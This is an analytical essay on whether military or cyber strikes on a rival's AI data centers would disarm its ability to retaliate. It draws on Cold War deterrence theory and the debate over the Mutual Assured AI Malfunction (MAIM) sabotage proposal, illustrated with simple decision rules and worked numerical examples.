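# Whether striking a rival's AI compute disarms its ability to retaliate

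## What a disarming first strike is, and what AI data centers do

A disarming first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the forces the victim would use to retaliate. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where fear of such an attack led governments to put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines. A state has a second-strike capability if the forces that survive a first strike could still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Most theories of nuclear deterrence depend on that capability, since a state that expects a devastating reply has little reason to attack.

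AI compute has since entered the same discussion. The term covers the chips that train or run AI models and the data centers that house and power them. The data centers are large, immobile and hard to hide, and governments increasingly treat the work done in them as a source of national power. Some proposals for keeping peace between AI rivals rely on mutual exposure, meaning that each side can damage the other's AI compute. One is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals would respond to a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

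The parallel with nuclear weapons may mislead, however, because a data center, unlike a missile silo, may not hold the means of retaliation. In that case, an attacker could destroy a data center worth billions of dollars and still face the victim's intact missiles, cyber units and armies.

### Why strategists feared a first strike

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American defense think tank RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on the forces a country would have left after an attack, and that the size of its arsenal beforehand is a poor guide to what would survive. He was disputing an assumption many Western writers held by the late 1950s, that nuclear weapons had made a major war between the superpowers irrational because each could destroy the other.

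The American deterrent then consisted mainly of bombers, which are easy to destroy on the ground. According to 1956 congressional hearings that Wohlstetter cited, the Strategic Air Command's bombers averaged 31 flying hours a month, or about four percent of the time, though many people believed that a third of its aircraft were aloft and ready at any moment. Spreading the bombers over more bases gave only limited protection, because a single missile costing about $16 million could destroy a squadron that cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favored the attacker by roughly ten to one. Bases near the Soviet Union were even more vulnerable, since Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield there as at intercontinental range, and with less warning.

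The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that the bombs would probably never arrive. He put the chance of any one of the ten aircraft surviving the barrage at around one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters.

Survival was also only one of six requirements he set for a retaliatory force. The force must be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. A force that fails to meet any one of these requirements cannot retaliate successfully, even if it meets the others. For example, a submarine that survives an attack cannot retaliate if it never receives its orders. The need to make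 and transmit a decision is the requirement most relevant to computers.

When forces are vulnerable, each side may also attack out of fear of the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents who both preferred peace could still frighten each other into war. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

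Schelling turned this into a small game. Each player values peace at 1, simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise attack at h, and suffering one at −h. Since h is less than 1, neither wants war for its own sake. But there is a known probability P that the opponent will attack anyway, through error or irrationality. A player who waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph. A player who attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

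P < 1 − h.

If h is 0.5, peace survives any probability of irrational attack below one half. If h is 0.9, a probability just over one in ten ends it. Schelling had expected each side's fear to gradually increase the other's, but in this model both players hold back below the limit and attack at once above it.

The capacity to disarm an opponent raises h, the value of a surprise attack. The more retaliation an attack would prevent, the closer h comes to the value of peace, and the less suspicion it takes to start a war. Strategists call the opposite condition crisis stability, in which neither side gains by attacking first when war seems likely. Schelling even found cases in which a player does better by visibly reducing his own ability to achieve surprise, because this removes the opponent's reason to shoot first.

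Strategists call attacks on the enemy's weapons counterforce and attacks on cities or industry countervalue. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observed that a weapon able to find and destroy missiles creates a temptation to strike first, while a weapon able to hurt only people does not, because using it early does not reduce the enemy's ability to retaliate. On this reasoning, hard-to-find missile submarines on both sides are reassuring, and a government should worry more about protecting its bombers than its cities. Schelling noted that a retaliatory force, unlike Chicago, can be hidden or buried, and that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten percent chance of surviving.

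Like Chicago, a large data center is physically vulnerable to attack. Whether this endangers crisis stability depends on how much its owner relies on the data center to retaliate.

### Disarming, pre-emptive and preventive strikes

Three terms for attacks are easy to confuse, partly because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Disarming" describes the effect the attacker hopes to have on the victim's forces. A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack, whatever the target. A preventive denial strike aims to stop or delay a rival's future capability and leaves its present forces largely intact, as when a state bombs a reactor years before the reactor could yield a weapon.

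A single attack can fit more than one description. Soviet missiles fired at American bomber bases during a crisis would have been both pre-emptive and disarming. A state that expects an invasion might bomb the ports the invaders would sail from, which would be pre-emptive but could not disarm the enemy. A raid on a training cluster, a large concentration of chips that a developer uses to create a new AI model, would usually be a preventive denial strike.

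The time available also differs. A government considering pre-emption believes it has hours or days, and Schelling's game describes the pressure that belief creates. A government considering preventive denial may have months to negotiate, threaten or wait for better intelligence. If it does strike, the state it attacks will still have its armed forces and time to choose a reply.

### When a strike pays

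A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A strike pays if

B > q × C × (1 − d).

B is the attacker's benefit from striking rather than holding back, q is the chance that the victim retaliates, and C is the damage that its full retaliation would do. The last term, d, is the fraction of the victim's power to retaliate that the strike destroys.

Whether a strike is worthwhile depends heavily on d, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the benefit is worth 10 units, that full retaliation would inflict a loss of 100, and that the victim would retaliate with probability 0.8. A strike that removes none of the victim's forces has an expected loss of 80, far more than the benefit. A strike that removes 90 percent of the retaliation has an expected loss of 8, slightly less than the benefit. The break-even point is d = 0.875, so an attacker with modest aims has to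 disarm its victim almost completely.

This simplified rule assumes that the attacker is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, though few leaders facing nuclear war would be. It also treats q as fixed, although the strike may change it. A victim that expects a second wave may fire whatever it has left, while one that has lost little can hold its forces back and bargain. B is not always small, either. Wohlstetter stressed that a government compares the risks of attacking with those of waiting, and that a looming defeat elsewhere, or fear of being attacked, could make a surprise attack seem safer.

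Reaching a high d against a nuclear arsenal requires a high probability of destroying each missile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the victim has 200 missiles and the attack destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is 200 × 0.1 = 20, and the probability that none survives is 0.9^200, or about 0.7 in a billion. For a 50% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need to destroy each one with a probability of about 0.997.

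More warheads quickly improve the attacker's odds. If two independent shots at each missile raise the kill probability to 0.99, the expected number of survivors drops to two and the chance of destroying every missile rises to about 13 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, and its failure could help either side. If the victim's radar detects the attack in time, the victim may launch many missiles before the warheads land. If the attack severs the victim's communications, many surviving missiles may not be launched.

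### Lieber and Press on counterforce, and the replies

For much of the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy all of the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that this is no longer so. In *The End of MAD*, Lieber and Press (2006) claimed that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could escape devastating retaliation.) American weapons had improved while Russia's force had shrunk. According to Notre Dame's summary of the research, *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance*, Russia had 55 percent fewer intercontinental missiles than in 1990, 39 percent fewer strategic bombers and 80 percent fewer ballistic-missile submarines.

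Lieber and Press used an exchange model, which assigns warheads to targets and computes the chance that each target survives. They later explained in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that Cold War analysts had used the same kind of model to demonstrate stalemate. With modern accuracy as an input, the model now suggested that a disarming strike could destroy even Russia's arsenal. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they extended the argument to the technologies that erode a state's ability to hide and protect its weapons.

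In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy*, an exchange of letters, Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007) challenged the implications of the 2006 model, and one correspondent, James Wirtz, also challenged its assumptions. The modelled attack used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets. The model assumed that the attack would catch Russia's submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons, and that Russian warning would come too late to matter. Wirtz argued that these premises largely produced the result. No president has a motive for such a gamble in calm times, when forces are exposed, and in a crisis, when a motive might appear, Russia would remove the opportunity by sending submarines to sea and dispersing its launchers. Lieber and Press had themselves written that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. They replied that none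 of the letters refuted their finding that a disarming strike was feasible, which is fair only if one accepts their assumption of surprise.

Leitenberg (2026) lists practical constraints that add to the doubt about counterforce, including the reliability and accuracy of the attacking missiles, "fratricide" (the tendency of one warhead's explosion to disable the next) and the possibility that the victim launches while under attack.

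Time also helps the defender. Lieber and Press conceded in 2016 that many countries, given enough time and motivation, could make their forces much harder to destroy. One way is to build more weapons. Schelling illustrated this with a hypothetical state that needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, where each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with too few. If it has 400, the attacker must fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) described China's arsenal as growing from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, with an American government projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

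### Why a few survivors may be enough

Another objection in the letters concerns the decision rule itself. Tom Sauer argued that one accurate, invulnerable nuclear weapon is enough for deterrence, because he could imagine hardly any dispute over which the United States would accept the loss of a major city. Wirtz thought the prospect of even a couple of warheads in reply would terrify leaders more than the chance of catching an opponent by surprise would tempt them. He cited an earlier estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many Americans as possible, would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people.

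The same point comes up in current debates about AI. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that one missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one boat escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

Damage does not fall in proportion to the number of weapons destroyed, because the first few warheads that get through hit the largest cities and later ones add less. The share of retaliation removed therefore has to measure harm prevented, since a count of wrecked launchers will overstate it. In the invented example, 20 missiles out of 200 survive, which looks like a d of 0.9. If those 20 could do half the damage of the full force, the true d is 0.5, the attacker's expected loss is 40 units instead of 8, and a strike worth 10 units is no longer worthwhile.

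Wohlstetter would have disputed Sauer's conclusion. He thought civil defense might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs within tolerable limits, and the Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. Surviving weapons must also clear his remaining hurdles. But the two disagree about how many weapons must survive to deter an attack. Both assume that the attacker is targeting the weapons that would be used to retaliate, which may not be true of an attack on AI compute.

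### What data centers do

Data centers do three kinds of work that matter here, and the loss of each would hurt in a different way.

Training creates a new AI model. Thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, process data in step for weeks or months and gradually adjust the numerical values, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in files, and engineers save copies as training proceeds, so destroying a training cluster does not erase the model if a copy is stored elsewhere. But the owner cannot finish that model, or build the next one, until it finds or replaces enough chips.

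Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. Each copy of the model needs far fewer chips than training does, and an operator can spread the copies over many sites. A strike on inference capacity takes effect at once because fewer copies can run, but the owner can shift work to surviving sites and choose which users lose access. A government at war could cut off consumer chatbots to keep models running for its intelligence analysts.

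Data centers also provide the ordinary cloud storage, databases and general computing that banks, shops, hospitals and ministries rent. Much of this involves no AI. An outage can stop payments or lock officials out of their records, and it may disrupt military logistics, but it doesn't damage any weapons.

The same site may do all of this work, and many AI chips can switch between training and inference. Someone who hears only that an attack "destroyed a data center" therefore learns little about what the owner can no longer do.

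Nuclear retaliation is the clearest test of whether any of it counts as a retaliatory force. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's fellow guest on Rodriguez's podcast, said an attacker can undermine a second-strike capability by destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defenses that stop the missiles in flight. Data centers hold no warheads, so an attack on them could disarm a nuclear state only by disabling those networks, and only if launch orders depended on the computers inside.

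Little public evidence suggests that nuclear forces depend on AI data centers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on how AI may affect the nuclear balance, says that states have automated parts of their nuclear systems since the 1960s without machine learning. The American system for sending launch orders relays them automatically to commanders in the field once a human activates it. The article says it is too early to assess empirically how integrating AI into nuclear forces affects them. The United States also committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The best present estimate of d for a great power's nuclear retaliation after a strike on commercial AI compute is therefore close to zero.

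The effect on conventional and cyber forces is less settled. The article predicts that militaries will want AI to recognize patterns in surveillance data, coordinate crewed and uncrewed units, and advise commanders. If those functions run in a few large data centers, a strike on the centers could weaken the victim's reply. It could not do so directly if they run on servers at bases or on chips aboard the vehicles themselves. Another risk is entanglement, in which nuclear and non-nuclear functions share the same systems and an attack on one threatens the other. An attacker who meant only to slow a rival's AI research might then appear to be attacking its nuclear command.

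Training clusters could also threaten an enemy's second-strike capability, because a future model might help its owner find the enemy's submarines or mobile missiles. Winter-Levy doubts this will be easy, because the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and the hunted side can use decoys and jamming. But a government that took the possibility seriously could want to destroy a rival's cluster to protect its own second-strike capability. Such a strike would aim to keep the rival from developing the model, and the rival could still retaliate with its existing weapons.

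Schelling's reasoning about cities only partly applies here. Destroying a city does not disarm the enemy, and in his scheme the ability to do it creates no temptation to strike first. Destroying a training cluster also disarms nobody today, but it may bring a large benefit by depriving a rival of future capabilities. The temptation comes from that benefit, B, alone. With d near zero, the decision rule reduces to B > q × C, the same rule that applies to any attack on a fully armed opponent. Such an attack can be worthwhile only if the benefit is very large, the victim is weak, or the victim is unlikely to retaliate.

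Three questions follow for any attack on compute, real or imagined:

- What does it destroy? Chips, buildings, power supply, an unfinished training run and live services are different losses, and they determine what the attacker gains.
- What can the victim still do? The answer lies in the missiles, aircraft, cyber units and troops that work without the lost compute, and it fixes both d and the damage still to come.
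- How does the victim respond? It may choose retaliation in kind, which hits the same type of target, or cross-domain retaliation, which uses a different means or a different type of target. It may also do nothing, and the likelihood of that is what an attacker has to judge when it puts a number on q.

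## A deterrence proposal built on mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rival states could restrain one another's AI programs by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, in which a state holds its weapons back until an enemy attacks. Under MAIM, a state instead acts first to stop a project it fears.

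### The threat and the ladder of sabotage

The argument concerns superintelligence, which Hendrycks and his co-authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state would most likely reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The leading state could then develop missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than its rivals could counter them.

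Those rivals would have little reason to trust the leader's promises. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would also be in danger if the leader lost control of the system. In either case, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened state to disable the project rather than wait to see how it turns out. They describe a ladder of ways to do this, from mild to severe:

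- Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with training so that the finished model performs badly.
- Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or on the power plants that supply it.
- Physical attacks on the data centers.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

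They put most weight on the lower steps and write of the "relative ease" of cyber espionage and sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) extends the ladder to tactical nuclear strikes and to nuclear detonations high above the United States that would wreck electronics over a wide area. He thinks the steps become much less likely toward the top.

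MAIM is both a recommendation and a forecast that states will behave this way by default, because AI projects are easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to bury easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

The proposal recommends that governments make this behavior more predictable. They should tell one another which projects they would find intolerable, prepare the means to disable them, and learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves consumers. They should also build data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

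Putting AI data centers in remote areas would make a strike less deadly, but it might also make a rival more willing to order one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes that states sometimes place likely targets near civilians instead, so that an attack will seem more likely to escalate and their threats of retaliation will be more credible.

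### Superintelligence as a future disarming weapon

Hendrycks and his co-authors are mainly worried about what AI compute could produce later. A superintelligence might find a rival's submarines, disable its command networks or intercept its missiles. In the decision rule's terms, its owner would have a high d against everyone else, so rivals would have a motive to destroy the training cluster beforehand.

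Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a related warning, which The Washington Times (2025) reported that March. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks), Mitre imagined an AI so good at exploiting weaknesses in enemy cyber defenses that it would provide a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts "splendid first strike", nuclear strategists' term for a completely successful disarming strike. In his written testimony, Mitre said such an attack would completely disable a retaliatory cyberstrike. The enemy would still have its missiles, so the attack would cancel a nuclear deterrent only if it also reached the networks that carry launch orders.

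James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI will give any state such power over nuclear forces. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. Better computers cannot supply missing information, and the defender can add to the uncertainty with decoys, random movements and hidden weapons. He passes on a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. The effect of a cyberattack on command networks would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb.

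In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, questioned an earlier step in the argument by pointing out that no country may ever gain a large lead. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States at the time, and thought it could probably steal American models if it wanted to. The reply about recursion answers the point about China's small lag better than the point about theft, because a country that steals each new model also shares in the recursion, although a shortage of chips might limit how much it could benefit.

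Fearon argues persuasively that a government could not be confident of disarming a nuclear rival, since a counterforce strike requires near-certainty against each weapon. But a government that doesn't share his assessment may still fear being disarmed. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its real capabilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants were told that China had begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within a year. Their belief in a first-mover advantage affected how willing they were to consider destabilizing responses. The benefit from striking, B, therefore depends on what a government thinks the rival's project will produce, and it can be very large even if Fearon is right.

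### Whether the threat would stop a developer

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. The state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the state may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

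To illustrate this objection with invented numbers, suppose the program is worth 100 units to its owner and sabotage would also wreck equipment worth 10. Halting yields nothing, while continuing yields an expected 100(1 − m) − 10m, where m is the probability that sabotage succeeds. Continuing is therefore better unless m exceeds about 91 percent, so the threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to work.

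Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both points may be true, but neither explains why a determined state would stop.

A stronger part of the proposal is to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a state could comply without giving up AI development altogether. This narrow demand is easier to enforce because it leaves the developer with something to lose. Suppose that a program without recursion is worth 40 to its owner and that rivals leave a compliant program alone. The state then compares 40 with 100(1 − m) − 10m, and stopping the recursion is better once m exceeds about 55 percent.

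It is uncertain how high m would be. Mazarr argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites, though this leaves open how much delay strikes would cause. Cyberattacks would carry less risk of war, but Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the main constraint has been a shortage of experts, which AI will relieve. That would make sabotage more effective in the same years that rivals became more anxious to use it.

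### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

A saboteur has to know when to act, and Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals would often misjudge this. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but progress may come from algorithms and new model designs, which are harder to observe. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had developed with much less infrastructure than American developers used. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies could report it, and the work may be spread across many companies and sites. Spying could also worsen relations, especially since an agent who monitors a rival's project can steal from it.

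Arnold worries that misjudging a rival's AI work in either direction could be disastrous. A government that missed a real breakthrough might be dominated, while one that mistook a national cloud computing program for a race to superintelligence might start a needless war. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's work with near paranoia.

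Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argued that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. MAIM, they said, at least includes inspections and agreed warnings that would reduce it. Most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. They added that red lines need not be exact, because early, mild sabotage would signal to a developer that it had gone too far.

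Their answer is partly right, since governments would watch and fear one another's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But the proposal also encourages governments to act on those fears, so it matters a great deal how much evidence they would require first. Suppose stopping a genuine bid for dominance is worth 200 units to a rival, stopping a harmless project is worth nothing, and the rival expects retaliation to do 50 units of harm. The expected benefit of sabotage exceeds the expected harm once the rival puts the chance of a genuine bid above 25 percent. Even with perfectly calibrated estimates, a rival that acted at that threshold would hit a harmless project three times out of four.

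### What deters the saboteur

The example also bears on the central dispute between MAIM's authors and their critics. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work:

- a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line,
- the victim can see it coming,
- the victim knows who launched it,
- its own forces survive,
- its reply will get through,
- neither side is likely to lose control of its weapons, and
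- both sides understand all this.

They judged that MAIM fails some of these conditions and that it is unclear whether it meets the rest. For instance, no single event marks when AI development becomes intolerable, and a developer could advance in steps too small to provoke a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the comparison applies the wrong standard, because "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." A state sabotages a project when it sees an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked it. MAIM also doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if it would never learn who was responsible. They described MAIM as "preemption" and compared it to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. In the terms used here, most such attacks would be preventive denial strikes.

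The reply is right on a narrow point. A state can sabotage a rival's project without first absorbing an attack, so conditions about surviving one have little bearing on whether it can carry out the threat that is supposed to restrain the developer.

However, it does not explain what restrains the saboteur. Without the threat of retaliation, a state could attack any rival project that worried it even slightly. In the example above, the expected retaliation of 50 is the only reason to tolerate a project with a 20 percent chance of being a genuine bid. If the expected retaliation rises to 150, the threshold for sabotage rises from 25 percent to 75 percent. Above 200, sabotage is never worthwhile, even against a certain bid for dominance, and MAIM no longer restrains anyone. For MAIM to work, retaliation must therefore be severe enough to protect ordinary AI projects but mild enough to allow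 attacks on dangerous ones.

Secrecy makes this balance harder to strike. Suppose the victim has only an even chance of identifying the saboteur and retaliates only when it does. Expected retaliation falls from 50 to 25, and sabotage becomes worthwhile once the chance of a genuine bid reaches 12.5 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja treat unattributed sabotage as compatible with deterrence. It can still deter the developer, but it also removes much of what would stop a rival from acting on weak evidence. Mueller warns that retaliatory threats do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden.

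Open attacks could have the opposite problem, because retaliation might be too severe for MAIM to work. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that deterrence can work without exact red lines, since no rival seems eager to find out how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But the same threat could cover a cyberattack on the power plants that serve a data center, so their example shows retaliation deterring sabotage.

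The chance that the victim retaliates, q, also depends on how it views the attack. Today governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once officials understand the danger. They consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence to be aggression that rivals may answer in self-defense. Such a change in opinion could make outside powers more tolerant of sabotage, but the state that loses its data centers seems less likely to accept the argument.

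Delaney tried to estimate how these pressures would play out if the United States were developing the AI and China were the potential saboteur. He put the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 percent. If it did, he gave about a 60 percent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. These are one analyst's judgments, and he notes that the second depends on the third, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. He lists a commitment to severe retaliation among the possible policies for readers who would rather see the United States race ahead.

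### A game with exposed data centers and safe forces

Schelling used a game to show how fear of attack can drive two states to war when striking first disarms the opponent. A similar game models the case where data centers are exposed to attack but the forces that would retaliate are safe.

Two states each own data centers that the other can destroy. A state loses 40 units if its own are destroyed and gains 30 if its rival's are. If neither attacks, both receive 0. If one attacks, the other always retaliates in kind, so each ends up with 30 − 40 = −10. Striking first gives no advantage over striking second, because the missiles and cyber units used to retaliate are located outside the data centers.

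Suppose one state thinks its rival will attack with probability P. Its expected payoff is −10P if it waits and −10 if it attacks. Waiting is better unless the rival is certain to attack, and even then striking first gains nothing. A first strike saves neither the attacker's data centers nor any of its forces, so there is little pressure to strike first.

This changes if a first strike also removes a share d of the other side's ability to reply. In the notation of the decision rule, with C as the damage from full retaliation and q equal to 1, striking first yields B − C(1 − d). Being second yields B(1 − d) − C. With B at 30 and C at 40, the results are:

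| Share of retaliation removed (d) | Payoff from striking first | Payoff if the rival strikes first | Suspicion needed before striking first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | No suspicion is enough |
| 0.10 | −6 | −13 | Above 46% |
| 0.20 | −2 | −16 | Above 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | −17.5 | Any suspicion at all |

In this example, a fairly small difference in how much an attack on data centers weakens the rival's retaliation determines whether a crisis stays stable. Neither side has reason to rush if the attack leaves the rival's forces intact, but if it cuts the retaliation by a quarter, the slightest fear of being attacked is enough to make a side attack first.

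Preventive pressure does not depend on fear of attack. A state well behind in AI might value its own data centers at only 10 units and the destruction of the leader's at 30. It could then attack, suffer full retaliation in kind and still come out 20 units ahead. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it could neither sabotage nor steal its rivals' models.

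The leader can deter such an attack only by threatening something besides the laggard's data centers. Suppose it threatens cross-domain retaliation that would cause a loss of 100 units, and the laggard puts the chance of this at 30 percent. This adds 30 units to the 10 the laggard already expects to lose, and the total of 40 exceeds the attack's benefit of 30, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. If the laggard puts the chance at only 10 percent, its expected loss falls to 20 and the attack is worthwhile again. A strike that doesn't disarm the rival is therefore still attractive whenever its benefit, B, exceeds the loss the attacker expects from retaliation.

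Preventive pressure can also become urgent if the leader seems likely to finish its project within weeks, because the laggard may think it must act now or never. Reassurance that no attack is coming would do little to relieve this pressure, since it comes from the leader's progress.

### What would break the result

The result would most obviously fail if the retaliating forces depended on the targeted compute. Missiles and submarines seem largely independent of it, but the mildest and most likely forms of sabotage are cyberattacks, and cyber units may come to rely on AI models running in large data centers. A strike on those centers would then weaken the victim's ability to reply in kind, and the lower rows of the table would apply. The splendid first cyber strike would have the same effect without destroying any buildings.

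Rapid AI progress could also undermine deterrence. Mazarr points out that a side which reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the strike. A state could therefore attack first, hoping to delay its rival long enough to finish its own superintelligence and use it to defend itself. In the game, retaliation always arrives in time to matter, but if an opponent's capabilities change within weeks, forces that survive the first strike might still be useless by the time they act.

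The game also assumes that leaders understand it. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, believes such an attack would mean defeat, and concludes that it must attack first. If both sides' forces are safe from attack, that conclusion does not follow, because striking first does not prevent retaliation. But a frightened government might believe that it does, or might know too little about its rival's forces to tell.

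Unequal exposure would also weaken mutual deterrence. A state that had put its data centers under a mountain could destroy its rival's without fear of losing its own, and only the threat of retaliation in another domain would deter it. Entanglement between data centers and nuclear command would discourage a cautious attacker, but an attack that happened anyway could lead to nuclear war.

### Proposals to make AI harder to sabotage

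Two proposals from RAND would reduce exposure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) model their strategy on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can still fire after absorbing a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. They want the United States to avoid disaster during the race to AGI and keep as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

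Resilience reduces the attacker's benefit in the decision rule. If spare capacity and better protection halve what the laggard gains from an attack, from 30 units to 15, then expected retaliation of 20, previously too little to deter it, becomes enough. Countering the adversary's new weapons also helps, because a government that believes it could survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it by force.

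In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state must spend money and slow its research to put protection in place before any attack, and that an attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected, including power lines, chip factories and people. Hendrycks and Khoja object that a secretive and heavily protected race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". A rival that saw construction begin might attack before it was finished. Protection would also shield a bid for dominance as effectively as it shielded ordinary work.

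The disagreement is partly about whether a data center is more like a retaliatory weapon or a city. Cold War strategists generally wanted retaliatory weapons protected, but many were more doubtful about protecting cities, since a state whose cities were safe might be more willing to attack. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, treats training clusters somewhat like cities, as hostages that should stay exposed to restrain their owners. The comparison is weak in one way, because a training cluster, unlike a city, might become more dangerous to a rival that leaves it alone. Exposure therefore gives the rival a reason to strike as well as the means to punish.

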